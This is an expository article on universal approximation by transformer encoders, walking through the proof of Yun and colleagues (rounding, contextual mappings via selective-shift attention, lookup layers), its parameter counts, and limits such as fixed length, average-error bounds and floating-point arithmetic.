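# Universal function approximation by transformer encoders, and attention as a feature map

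## The transformer encoder as a mathematical function, and what universal approximation means

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as sentences. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and essentially all large language models now use some form of it. The network represents each item of its input, called a token, as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, a self-attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately.

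A family of functions has the universal approximation property for a class of target functions if, for every target in the class and every error tolerance, some member of the family comes within that tolerance of the target. Mathematicians proved that simple neural networks have this property around 1989. *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for transformers, covering continuous functions between sequences of a fixed length.

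The theorem concerns encoders. An encoder, such as BERT, takes in the whole input at once, lets every token draw on every other, and gives its output in a single pass. A decoder writes its output one token at a time and feeds each new token back in, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that practitioners have moved from encoders to decoders such as GPT, Claude and Gemini because decoders can generate text.

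### One encoder block

The input is a $d$-by-$n$ matrix $X$ whose $n$ columns each represent one token as $d$ numbers. A transformer block is a function that takes such a matrix and returns another of the same size.

The self-attention layer contains one or more heads. A head has three matrices of weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn each token's vector $x_j$ into a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, each with $m$ numbers. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token, including token $i$ itself. These $n$ numbers are the attention scores. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

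$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(k_j^\top q_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(k_l^\top q_i)}.$$

With these weights the head forms the average $\sum_j a_{ji} v_j$, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the result back into $d$ numbers. The layer adds up the results of its $H$ heads and adds that sum to the vector that token $i$ already had. For all tokens at once, with softmax acting on each column of the $n$-by-$n$ matrix of scores, this reads

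$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = X + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h W_V^h X \cdot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left[(W_K^h X)^\top (W_Q^h X)\right].$$

The feed-forward layer takes each column $z$ of this matrix and computes

$$z + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces every negative entry by zero and leaves the others alone. $W_1$ has $r$ rows, one for each hidden unit. The weights are the same for every column.

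The first term in both formulas is the layer's input. Through this skip connection, each layer adds to its input. Proofs use the skip connection heavily because setting a layer's weights to zero makes the layer return its input unchanged. A stack of alternating layers can therefore imitate a long sequence of only attention layers or only feed-forward layers.

These formulas come from Yun and colleagues and differ a little from the original design. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by the square root of the key size, a factor that $W_Q$ can absorb, and joined the heads in a way algebraically equivalent to the sum above. They also put layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, after every layer. Yun and colleagues left it out to simplify the analysis. This omission can matter more than the other differences, since Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that layer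 normalization can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how one models the normalization.

Theorists often replace softmax with hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest score, or splits it equally if several scores tie for highest. Multiplying all the scores by a large number brings softmax close to hardmax. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.731 and 0.269, while scores of 10 and 0 give 0.99995 and 0.00005. Scaling up the weight matrices scales up the scores, so theorists can build a network with hardmax, which makes the arithmetic simpler, and convert it to softmax at the end of the proof.

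A small example shows what each of the two layers does. It has two tokens with $d = 2$ and a single attention head whose four matrices are all the identity, so the queries, keys and values are the tokens themselves. The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 0.4)$ from a token's vector $(z_1, z_2)$ and adds the result to $z_1$. The first token is always $(1, 0)$, and the second is either $(0, 1)$ or $(0, 2)$.

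| Vector of the first token | Second token is (0, 1) | Second token is (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At the input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| After the feed-forward layer alone | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| After attention | (1.731, 0.269) | (1.731, 0.538) |
| After attention, then feed-forward | (1.731, 0.269) | (1.869, 0.538) |

The first token has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with its neighbour in both cases, so the weights are 0.731 and 0.269. Attention adds 0.731 times $(1, 0)$ and 0.269 times the second token. The first token's vector now depends on its neighbour, and the hidden unit outputs 0 when the neighbour contributes 0.269 and 0.138 when it contributes 0.538. Without attention, feed-forward layers could not tell the two cases apart at the first token, whatever their weights or number, because the first column of the output would depend only on the first column of the input.

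### Token order and positional encodings

A function $f$ on such matrices is permutation equivariant if reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and does nothing else. In symbols, $f(XP) = f(X)P$ for every permutation matrix $P$, a matrix that shuffles columns. Every block has this property. Write $S$ for the matrix of scores that a head computes from $X$. From $XP$ it computes $P^\top S P$, and softmax turns this into $P^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}[S]\,P$, so

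$$W_O W_V (XP)\cdot P^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}[S]\,P = \left(W_O W_V X\cdot\mathrm{softmax}[S]\right)P,$$

because $PP^\top$ is the identity. The feed-forward layer treats all columns alike, so shuffling before it or after it comes to the same thing.

A stack of equivariant blocks is also equivariant, which restricts the functions it can represent. In the sentence "dog bites dog", swapping the first and third tokens leaves the matrix $X$ unchanged, so a stack of any depth must give both "dog" tokens the same output and cannot mark one as the biter.

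The usual remedy is a positional encoding, a $d$-by-$n$ matrix $E$ with one column for each position in the sequence. The network computes $g(X + E)$ instead of $g(X)$, so the two dogs enter the first block as different vectors. For example, if all entries of $X$ are at least 0 and below 1, adding 0 to every entry of the first token, 1 to every entry of the second and so on gives each position its own range of values. The blocks remain equivariant, but a token's vector now also encodes its position. Vaswani and colleagues used sines and cosines of different wavelengths as encodings and found that learned ones gave nearly identical translation results. Yun and colleagues let $E$ be trainable, so in an existence proof one may choose it freely.

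### The classical theorem

The networks in the original theorems are much simpler than transformers. They take a vector $x$ of $k$ numbers, pass it through one hidden layer of $N$ units and return one number:

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,\varphi(y_j^\top x + \theta_j).$$

Here the activation function $\varphi$ is a fixed function of one variable, and the $\alpha_j$, $y_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took $\varphi$ to be any continuous function that tends to 1 at $\infty$ and to 0 at $-\infty$. He proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a sum $G$ of this form with $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ for all $x$ in the cube. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant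 $\varphi$ works, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. He extended the result to unbounded activations that can be combined to give a bounded one, such as ReLU, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Polynomial activations fail because the degree of the sum is limited. For example, a sum of polynomials of degree 3 has degree at most 3, however many units there are.

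The order of the quantifiers matters because the network is chosen last, after the target $f$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so its size and weights may depend on both. For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so no single network equals $x^2$ exactly. Five equal pieces, which take five hidden units, give an error of at most 0.01, and fifty pieces can reduce it to 0.0001. By the theorem, some network meets any given tolerance for any continuous target, but each tighter tolerance may require a new and larger network. No one network can approximate every target this way, since a network with fixed weights computes a single function.

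For transformers, $d$ and $n$ are also fixed before the network is chosen, because the target functions are defined on $d$-by-$n$ matrices. Under such a theorem, the network for eleven tokens can be unrelated to the one for ten. This matters when comparing transformers with Turing machines, because a single Turing machine accepts inputs of every length.

Cybenko's proof is short and works by contradiction. It assumes that the sums $G$ cannot get close to every continuous function. A standard theorem of functional analysis then gives a nonzero distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube, against which every $\varphi(y^\top x + \theta)$ integrates to zero. As $\varphi$ gets steeper, it approaches a function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the mass on each side of every plane must cancel out. Cybenko showed that only the zero distribution has this property,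 which contradicts the assumption. The proof shows that good weights exist but does not give a way to find them.

### Average error and worst-case error

"Within tolerance" can mean two things. The worst-case error, which Cybenko's theorem controls, is the largest gap between network and target over all inputs. The alternative is a kind of average over inputs, the $L^p$ distance:

$$d_p(f, g) = \left(\int \lVert f(X) - g(X)\rVert_p^p \, dX\right)^{1/p}, \qquad 1 \le p < \infty,$$

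where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p^p$ adds up the $p$-th powers of the sizes of all entries. With $p = 2$ it corresponds to the familiar mean squared error. Hornik treats both measures and ties the choice to the application: worst-case error if the network must do well on all inputs at once, average error if the inputs are random and average performance is what counts.

On the unit cube, a small worst-case error guarantees a small average error, but a small average error doesn't guarantee a small worst-case error. If a network with one output is off by 1 on a region that fills a ten-thousandth of the cube and is almost exactly right elsewhere, its $L^2$ distance from the target is about 0.01, while its worst-case error is 1. Cybenko faced the same problem in classification, where the target jumps from one value to another and a continuous network has to be wrong somewhere near the jump. He showed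 that the total volume of misclassified points can be made arbitrarily small, but his result does not guarantee where those points lie.

Yun and colleagues proved their theorem for the $L^p$ distance with finite $p$, which averages error over the input domain. This is a weaker result than the bound on worst-case error that many readers will take "universal approximator" to mean. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, for example, define the term by worst-case error and then list Yun and colleagues' 2019 result under it. A finite vocabulary and a fixed length allow only finitely many text inputs, and finitely many points have zero volume, so a bound on the average error does not by itself limit the error on any actual sentence.

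Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025) later gave a worst-case version for Hölder functions in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*. The output of a Hölder function changes by no more than a constant times a fixed power (at most 1) of the change in the input. Their construction for this stronger guarantee is much larger. It uses $3^{dn}$ heads and $2 + 2dn$ blocks, compared with one head, two blocks and a very wide feed-forward layer for average error. For two tokens of two numbers each, the worst-case construction has 81 heads and ten blocks. These figures are upper bounds, so a smaller construction may exist.

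### Why transformers need a theorem of their own

The classical theorem applies if the $d$-by-$n$ matrix is written as a single vector of $dn$ numbers, but the resulting network is not a transformer. Each of its hidden units has a separate weight for every entry of every token, so a single unit can compute any linear combination of the whole input. A transformer's feed-forward layer has weights for one token's vector and reuses them at every position. In the original transformer, with $d = 512$ and 2,048 hidden units, $W_1$ holds about a million weights regardless of input length. A hidden layer of the same width that took in 100 tokens at once would need about 105 million.

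The classical theorem, applied to the feed-forward layer, yields only functions that act on each token separately and identically. Everything else has to come from attention, which is also limited. Each score compares two tokens at a time, the head uses the same $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for every pair, and after softmax it only takes a weighted average. Yun and colleagues point out that earlier theorems about networks with skip connections do not carry over either, because of the shared weights. This difficulty disappears when $n = 1$, because there is no other token to attend to and the transformer is an ordinary network with skip connections. For larger $n$, the proof had to show that pairwise comparisons, repeated over enough blocks, can make every token's vector depend on all $n$ tokens in whatever way the target requires.

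### Existence and training

A universal approximation theorem concerns expressivity, or what a network can do with some setting of its weights. Learnability concerns whether training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them on examples, finds such a setting. The early papers did not always distinguish the two carefully. Hornik writes in his abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned", although his theorems establish only that suitable networks exist. Cybenko, by contrast, wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and suspected that the overwhelming majority of problems would require astronomical numbers of hidden units. Abbasi and Hooshmand write that the guarantees for transformers often establish only existence and do not address optimization. Even a proof that writes the weights down, as the one by Yun and colleagues does, gives no reason to expect training to find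 them. Much of the theoretical literature has continued to focus on expressivity, according to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026).

The gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn appears even in very simple functions. PARITY takes a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is even. Transformers with layer normalization can represent it but fail to learn it in practice. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output for a given string. For PARITY, every flip changes the output, so no string has sensitivity zero. They proved that the weight settings that compute functions with too few zero-sensitivity strings have volume zero, so random initialization will almost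 surely miss them. MAJORITY, which reports whether ones outnumber zeros, has exponentially many such strings, and transformers learned it reliably in their experiments.

The proof covers only the start of training, but in Kövér and colleagues' experiments the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. They also require one setting of the weights to work for strings of every length, which a universal approximation theorem does not. At a fixed length, PARITY is a finite table of values, and a continuous function can be drawn through any such table, so a worst-case approximation theorem for continuous functions covers it.

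## The theorem of Yun and colleagues and the steps of its proof

Yun and colleagues proved two theorems, one for encoders without positional encodings and one for encoders with them. Both use very narrow blocks, with two attention heads of size 1 (so each query, key and value is a single number) and four hidden units in the feed-forward layer. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all functions that stacks of such blocks, of any depth, can compute.

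Without positional encodings, the theorem covers functions $f$ from $d$-by-$n$ matrices to $d$-by-$n$ matrices that are continuous, permutation equivariant and have compact support, meaning $f$ is zero outside some bounded region. For every such $f$, every $p$ with $1 \le p < \infty$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $g$ in $\mathcal{T}$ with $d_p(f, g) \le \varepsilon$.

Positional encodings remove the symmetry condition. Let $f$ be any continuous function from a compact (closed and bounded) set of $d$-by-$n$ matrices to $d$-by-$n$ matrices. For every $p$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same ranges as before, there exist a $g$ in $\mathcal{T}$ and an encoding matrix $E$ such that the function $X \mapsto g(X + E)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ in the same distance.

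The width of the blocks does not depend on the number of tokens, the target or the tolerance. Each block has $17d + 6$ weights, including the two biases that the proof adds to the queries. The depth has no limit. Practical encoders are instead wide and shallow. The version of BERT that Yun and colleagues used in their experiments has 12 heads and 3,072 hidden units per block, but only 12 blocks. The theorems also cover wider blocks, because a wide block can compute the same function as a narrow one if its surplus weights are zero.

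### From the target to a table of values

The proof reaches $g$ through two intermediate functions. The first, $\bar f$, is a version of the target that is constant on small cubes. The second, $\bar g$, comes from a modified transformer that uses hardmax in place of softmax and simpler activation functions in place of ReLU. The total error is at most the sum of three parts:

$$d_p(f, g) \le d_p(f, \bar f) + d_p(\bar f, \bar g) + d_p(\bar g, g).$$

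To define $\bar f$, we first rescale the inputs so that $f$ is zero outside the unit cube, the set of inputs whose $dn$ entries all lie between 0 and 1. We then cut the unit cube into $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ small cubes of side $\delta$, where $1/\delta$ is a whole number. Throughout each small cube, $\bar f$ takes the value of $f$ at its centre.

A continuous function with compact support is uniformly continuous, so there is a single $\delta$ such that, at every input, changing each entry by less than $\delta$ changes the output by less than $\varepsilon/3$. Hence $\bar f$ stays within $\varepsilon/3$ of $f$ at every input. The function $\bar f$ is also permutation equivariant, because reordering the columns of an input moves it to the cube whose centre is the original centre with its columns reordered in the same way.

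This replaces a continuous function with a finite table. With one number per token, three tokens and $\delta = 0.1$, the table has 1,000 entries, one per cube. The input $(0.42, 0.17, 0.88)$ lies in the cube whose lowest corner is $(0.4, 0.1, 0.8)$, and $\bar f$ gives it the value of $f$ at the cube's center, $(0.45, 0.15, 0.85)$. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, describe the strategy as reducing approximation to memorization, since the network then only has to return the right output for each of finitely many inputs.

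### Rounding the input

The modified network must output the value assigned to the cube that contains the input. Feed-forward layers round the input to the corner of its cube, attention layers give every token a code for the whole rounded input, and more feed-forward layers turn the codes into outputs. The proof uses the skip connections to bypass unneeded layers.

The modified activation $\phi$ may be any function of one variable made of at most three straight pieces, at least one of them constant, and it may jump between pieces. With such an activation, one hidden unit per layer is enough.

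Rounding works on one row of the matrix at a time. For each $k = 0, 1, \dots, 1/\delta - 1$, one layer changes every entry $z$ of that row to

$$z + \phi(z - k\delta), \qquad \phi(t) = \begin{cases} -t & \text{if } 0 \le t < \delta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $z$ lies between $k\delta$ and $(k+1)\delta$, the layer subtracts the excess over $k\delta$, leaving $k\delta$. Otherwise it doesn't change $z$. For example, with $\delta = 0.1$, the entry 0.42 passes unchanged through the layers for $k = 0$ to 3. The layer for $k = 4$ subtracts 0.02, and the later layers don't change the resulting 0.4.

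Before these layers, another layer replaces every entry that is negative or at least 1 with $-\delta^{-nd}$, which is $-1{,}000$ in the example. This value marks the input as outside the unit cube, where the target is zero. Each row therefore takes $1/\delta + 1$ layers, and all $d$ rows together take $d/\delta + d$.

### Looking up the output

After rounding, a token's vector still contains information about that token only. The attention layers, which are the hardest part of the construction, have to add information about the other tokens. The lookup relies only on their result, which is a code for each token. The code is a single number $u^\top z$, a fixed linear combination of the entries of the token's vector $z$ after attention. If the columns of the rounded input are all different, its tokens have different codes. Two rounded inputs share a code only if one is a reordering of the other,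 and any two different codes are at least $\delta$ apart.

In the example, the attention layers of the construction give the tokens 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 the codes 6,668,067.4, 6,668,007.1 and 6,668,666.8. The token 0.4 would have a different code if its neighbours were different, so its code contains all the information a feed-forward layer needs to compute that token's output, even though the layer processes each token separately.

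The lookup uses one feed-forward layer per code. Let $c$ be a code, $z_c$ the vector that has this code after attention, and $a_c$ the output column that $\bar f$ prescribes for that token. The layer for $c$ computes

$$z + (a_c - z_c)\,\phi(u^\top z - c), \qquad \phi(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } -\delta/2 \le t < \delta/2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The hidden unit gives 1 for a token with code $c$, so the layer replaces $z_c$ with $a_c$, and it gives 0 for every other token, whose vector passes through unchanged. If the output for the token 0.4 in the example should be 0.25, the layer for its code adds $0.25 - 6{,}668{,}067.4$. Later layers will not alter the new value, because all the codes in this example exceed 900,000. The proof sketch in So's lecture slides *Transformers are universal approximators* (2020) says that the last stage only has to interpolate between points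 on a line.

All six orders of the three tokens use the same three codes and so the same three layers. If the input is $(0.88, 0.42, 0.17)$, the codes appear in a different order, and the outputs change order in the same way. The orders can share layers because the target is permutation equivariant.

The construction outputs zero for two kinds of input: those with an entry outside the unit cube, and those with two equal columns after rounding. In both cases the codes fall outside the range that the other inputs occupy, and a few extra layers detect this and set the whole matrix to zero. Zero is the correct output outside the unit cube. It is usually wrong for inputs with equal columns after rounding, but the error is acceptable because such inputs fill little volume when $\delta$ is small.

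"Little" depends heavily on $\delta$ and $d$. With $d = 1$, $n = 3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, rounding produces a repeated token for 28% of the unit cube, since only $10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 = 720$ of the 1,000 grid points have three different entries. With $\delta = 0.01$ the share falls to 3%. With $d = 4$, $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 0.45%, because a token can then take 10,000 values. In general, the share is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)\delta^d$. If $\bar f$ never exceeds size $B$, the resulting error is therefore at most

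$$d_p(\bar f, \bar g) \le B\left(\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)\,\delta^d\right)^{1/p},$$

which tends to zero as $\delta$ does.

### Returning to softmax and ReLU

The last approximation converts the modified network into an ordinary transformer. Large weights in the attention layers bring softmax as close to hardmax as the proof requires. In the feed-forward layers, four ReLU units replace each modified activation, which is why the theorem uses four hidden units.

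Each jump costs two units, which turn it into a steep ramp of some small width $\eta$. The activation that the lookup uses becomes

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(t + \tfrac{\delta}{2} + \eta\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(t + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(t - \tfrac{\delta}{2} + \eta\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(t - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\right].$$

This rises from 0 to 1 just before $t = -\delta/2$, stays at 1, and falls back to 0 just before $t = \delta/2$. It differs from the modified activation only on the two ramps.

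If an entry of the input lies on a ramp, rounding can leave the input between two grid points, and the lookup may then return a wrong value. Such inputs lie in thin layers along the faces of the small cubes. Making $\eta$ smaller shrinks the total volume of these layers but never eliminates them, because a continuous network cannot jump from one table value to the next.

A small enough $\delta$ makes both $d_p(f, \bar f)$ and $d_p(\bar f, \bar g)$ at most $\varepsilon/3$. With $\delta$ fixed, a sharp enough softmax and steep enough ramps make $d_p(\bar g, g)$ at most $\varepsilon/3$ as well. The three distances then sum to at most $\varepsilon$.

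The calculation also shows why the theorem controls only the average error. Cutting the target into cubes keeps the error below $\varepsilon/3$ at every input, but later steps of the proof break this bound at repeated tokens and near the faces of the cubes. These failures come from this construction. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, credit Alberti and colleagues (2023) with a similar theorem for the worst-case error.

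### How positional encodings remove the symmetry

For targets that depend on token order, Yun and colleagues use a positional encoding that adds 0 to every entry of the first token, 1 to every entry of the second, and so on. Two different orders of the same tokens then give matrices that are not reorderings of each other. For example, the inputs $(0.4, 0.1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.4, 0.1)$ become $(0.4, 1.1, 2.8)$ and $(0.8, 1.4, 2.1)$, which have different codes, so the lookup can give them unrelated outputs.

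The encoding also ensures that no two columns coincide after rounding, even when tokens repeat, so the modified network no longer has to exclude any of the cubes. The construction is longer, however, because the rounding and attention layers have to cover a range $n$ times as long and the lookup needs separate entries for every order of the tokens.

### Counting the layers

The table gives the number of layers for $\delta = 0.1$ in a small case and a slightly larger one. The lookup formula gives only the order of magnitude.

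| Stage | Layers without positional encodings | $d=1$, $n=3$ | $d=4$, $n=10$ | Layers with positional encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | $d/\delta + d$ | 11 | 44 | $dn/\delta$ |
| Attention | $\delta^{-d} + 1$ | 11 | 10,001 | $n\delta^{-d} + 1$ |
| Lookup | order $n(1/\delta)^{dn}/n!$ | about 500 | about $3 \times 10^{34}$ | order $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ |

In the small case, there are exactly 120 ways to choose three different values out of ten. Each choice needs three codes, so the lookup has 360 layers, plus two that clear the rejected inputs. The formula gives 500 because it does not exclude repeated tokens. With positional encodings, the three formulas give 30, 31 and 3,000 layers in the small case, and 400, 100,001 and $10^{41}$ in the larger one.

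The lookup accounts for almost all the layers. Kajitsuka and Sato later reduced the attention stage to a single softmax layer, but this removes only about 10,000 of the $10^{34}$ layers. Halving $\delta$ to improve the accuracy multiplies the size of the lookup by $2^{dn}$, which is 8 in the small case and about $10^{12}$ in the larger one.

The depth depends on the target as well as the tolerance, because both determine $\delta$. A target that changes more quickly needs a smaller $\delta$, and continuous functions can change arbitrarily quickly.

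### Whether the growth is avoidable

Yun and colleagues argue that exponential growth in the number of parameters is unavoidable in the worst case if the target has no smoothness beyond continuity. Approximating such a target by constants on cubes requires storing $dn$ output numbers per cube. Cubes that are reorderings of each other share these numbers, so the total is $dn(1/\delta)^{dn}/n!$. The construction has on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}/n!$ blocks with on the order of $d$ weights each, so its number of parameters is of the same order, which they conclude is optimal.

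This argument depends on the network needing one weight for every stored number. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, showed that ordinary feed-forward networks can use fewer. If the weights must change continuously as the target function changes, a network with $k$ inputs does need on the order of $(1/\delta)^k$ weights to match the accuracy of cubes of side $\delta$. Without that restriction, very deep networks of constant width need only about $(1/\delta)^{k/2}$, because a single weight can encode many table entries and later layers can extract them. Yarotsky also proved that no ReLU network can improve on this exponent.

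Transformers allow a similar saving. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that about $\sqrt{nN}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to store a label for every token of $N$ sequences of length $n$, provided that different tokens are not too close together, and that transformers with hardmax cannot do this with fewer. For $d = 4$, $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that suggests about $10^{17}$ parameters instead of $10^{36}$ (about 74 weights in each of $3 \times 10^{34}$ blocks). So the claim that the number of parameters is optimal fails unless there is a restriction on how the weights encode the table. The number still grows exponentially, with an exponent half as large. Smoother targets need fewer parameters.

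Yun and colleagues also compare their parameter count with that of a residual network, an ordinary feed-forward network with skip connections. In *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018), Lin and Jegelka had proved that such a network can approximate any integrable function even if each hidden layer has a single unit. If the input matrix is written as a vector of $dn$ numbers, their construction takes on the order of $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers with $dn$ parameters each, or $dn(1/\delta)^{dn}$ parameters in total. The transformer needs fewer parameters by a factor of $n!$, which is 6 for three tokens and about 3.6 million for ten.

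The transformer uses fewer parameters because the targets are symmetric. It is permutation equivariant by design, while the residual network has to store every order separately. If the target depends on input order, the transformer needs positional encodings, its parameter count is also of order $dn(1/\delta)^{dn}$, and the advantage disappears. The comparison covers only two particular constructions and does not establish the smallest possible size of either network.

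The large numbers apply to targets with no structure to exploit. A simple rule can require very little depth, even when the general construction would be enormous. In *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation*, Sun and Yang (2020) trained a transformer with three encoder layers and three decoder layers to replace each digit from 1 to 5 with that many copies of itself, so that 3 becomes 333. The model produced all its output tokens in parallel. On inputs of 30 digits, it got 95.7% of 1,000 test sequences entirely right. There are about $9 \times 10^{20}$ such inputs and only two million training examples, so the model cannot have relied on a table with an entry for each input.

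### What the theorems assume

Both the encoding matrix and the lookup depend on the fixed length $n$. Sun and Yang derived a version in which the output has a different length from the input, but both lengths are fixed. The more recent *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) covers causal transformers, whose attention has the same restriction as a decoder's, and requires a single finite set of weights to work for every length. Such networks can uniformly approximate a family of functions, one for each length, exactly when the family extends continuously to a larger space that includes the limits of finite inputs. This condition excludes some families, whereas the fixed-length theorem applies to every continuous function.

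Both theorems also restrict the inputs to a bounded region. Without positional encodings, the target is zero outside that region, and the marker inserted by the rounding layers lets the network return zero there. With positional encodings, there is no guarantee outside the region. For instance, a first token with the value 1.3 enters the network exactly as a second token with the value 0.3 would.

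The blocks also lack layer normalization. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) replaces the explicit construction with general conditions that one can check for many kinds of attention, which avoids the long chain of rounding, codes and lookup. This framework also leaves out normalization layers.

Finally, the proof assumes exact real arithmetic. For $d = 4$, $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the codes lie between about $10^{83}$ and $10^{87}$, while the largest single-precision number is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Double precision can represent numbers that large, but a 64-bit format has at most $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different values, and the lookup requires about $10^{34}$ different codes. The construction therefore cannot run as written on ordinary hardware.

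Park and colleagues studied what remains true if every operation rounds its result to a floating-point number. In their model a transformer adds numbers from left to right, and rounding can stop further terms from changing a long sum. For example, in an 8-bit format with two bits for the fractional part of the significand, adding 1.25 repeatedly gives 1.25, 2.5, 4, 5 and so on, and reaches 16 at the eleventh term. The next sum, 17.25, rounds back to 16, so eleven copies of a token give the same sum as twelve.

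As a result, sequence length matters, unlike in the original theorem. With $b$ such bits, floating-point transformers can represent every permutation equivariant function exactly if $n \le 6 \cdot 2^b - 2$, but not if $n \ge 9 \cdot 2^b$. For the 8-bit format, these limits are 22 and 36 tokens. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format with seven such bits, they are 766 and 1,152.

Rounding also affects symmetry and positional encodings. The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of its terms, so a transformer can distinguish some token orders without a positional encoding. Swapping the first two tokens is the only reordering guaranteed to swap the corresponding outputs and change nothing else. Adding a positional encoding can also destroy information. In the 8-bit format, adding 16 to either 1 or 1.25 gives 16. Park and colleagues proved that every nonzero encoding merges some pairs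 of values like this. Giving the position its own coordinate, instead of adding it to the token's entries, avoids the loss. The tokens are then all different, and floating-point transformers can represent every function on such inputs if the format has enough distinct numbers for the positions.

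## How attention gives every token a code for the whole input

The lookup at the end of the proof only works if each token comes with a number that identifies the whole input. Yun and colleagues call a function that supplies such numbers a contextual mapping, and introduce it with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The word "I" enters the network as the same vector in both sentences, and a feed-forward layer gives equal outputs for equal vectors. If the target function gives the two occurrences different outputs, attention must first make their vectors different.

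Formally, let $\mathbb{L}$ be a finite set of inputs, each with $n$ tokens. A map $q$ that assigns one number to each token of each input is a contextual mapping if

1. for every input $L$ in $\mathbb{L}$, the $n$ numbers in $q(L)$ are all different, and
2. for any two different inputs $L$ and $L'$ in $\mathbb{L}$, no number in $q(L)$ also appears in $q(L')$.

The two sentences therefore need six different numbers, including two for "I" and two for "am". A particular target may need fewer. For example, if "am" should have the same output in both sentences, its two occurrences could share a number. The definition requires all six so that the same mapping works for every target.

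Without positional encodings, no transformer can meet the second condition in full, because reordering the tokens only reorders their numbers. Yun and colleagues therefore require it only for inputs that are not reorderings of each other. They also exclude inputs with repeated tokens.

Using the average of all the tokens as the code separates the two sentences, which differ in one word, but inputs that differ in two or more words can have the same average. With one-number tokens, for example, the inputs $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4)$ and $(0.9, 0.2, 0.3)$ both have an average of about 0.467, so a feed-forward layer that receives the token 0.9 together with the average gives the same output for both.

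### The selective shift

Yun and colleagues build their contextual mapping from attention layers that each raise only the tokens in a chosen interval. Suppose the tokens are single numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$. A hardmax head with threshold $b$ gives token $k$ the score $z_k(z_j - b)$ when it updates token $j$, and it uses $z_k$ itself as the value. If $z_j$ is above $b$, the factor $z_j - b$ is positive and the largest token has the highest score. If $z_j$ is below $b$, the sign flips and the smallest token wins. The head therefore returns

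$$\psi_b(z)_j = \begin{cases} \max_k z_k & \text{if } z_j > b, \\ \min_k z_k & \text{if } z_j < b. \end{cases}$$

A second head has a higher threshold $b'$, and the layer subtracts its output from the first head's output. For a token between the thresholds, the difference is the maximum minus the minimum. For any other token, both heads return the same number, so the difference is zero.

After rounding, every token is a multiple of $\delta$. The construction uses one attention layer for each possible value $l = 0, \delta, 2\delta, \dots, 1-\delta$, in increasing order, with thresholds $l - \delta/2$ and $l + \delta/2$. Each layer multiplies the difference by $1/\delta$ and adds the result to the token.

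With $\delta = 0.25$ there are four such layers, and each multiplies the difference by 4. The inputs $[0, 0.75]$ and $[0.25, 0.5]$ have the same average, 0.375, but the layers treat them differently:

| After the layer for | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | [0, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 0 | [3, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 0.25 | [3, 0.75] | [1.25, 0.5] |
| 0.5 | [3, 0.75] | [1.25, 3.5] |
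| 0.75 | [3, 9.75] | [1.25, 3.5] |
| (last layer) | [627, 633.75] | [225.25, 227.5] |

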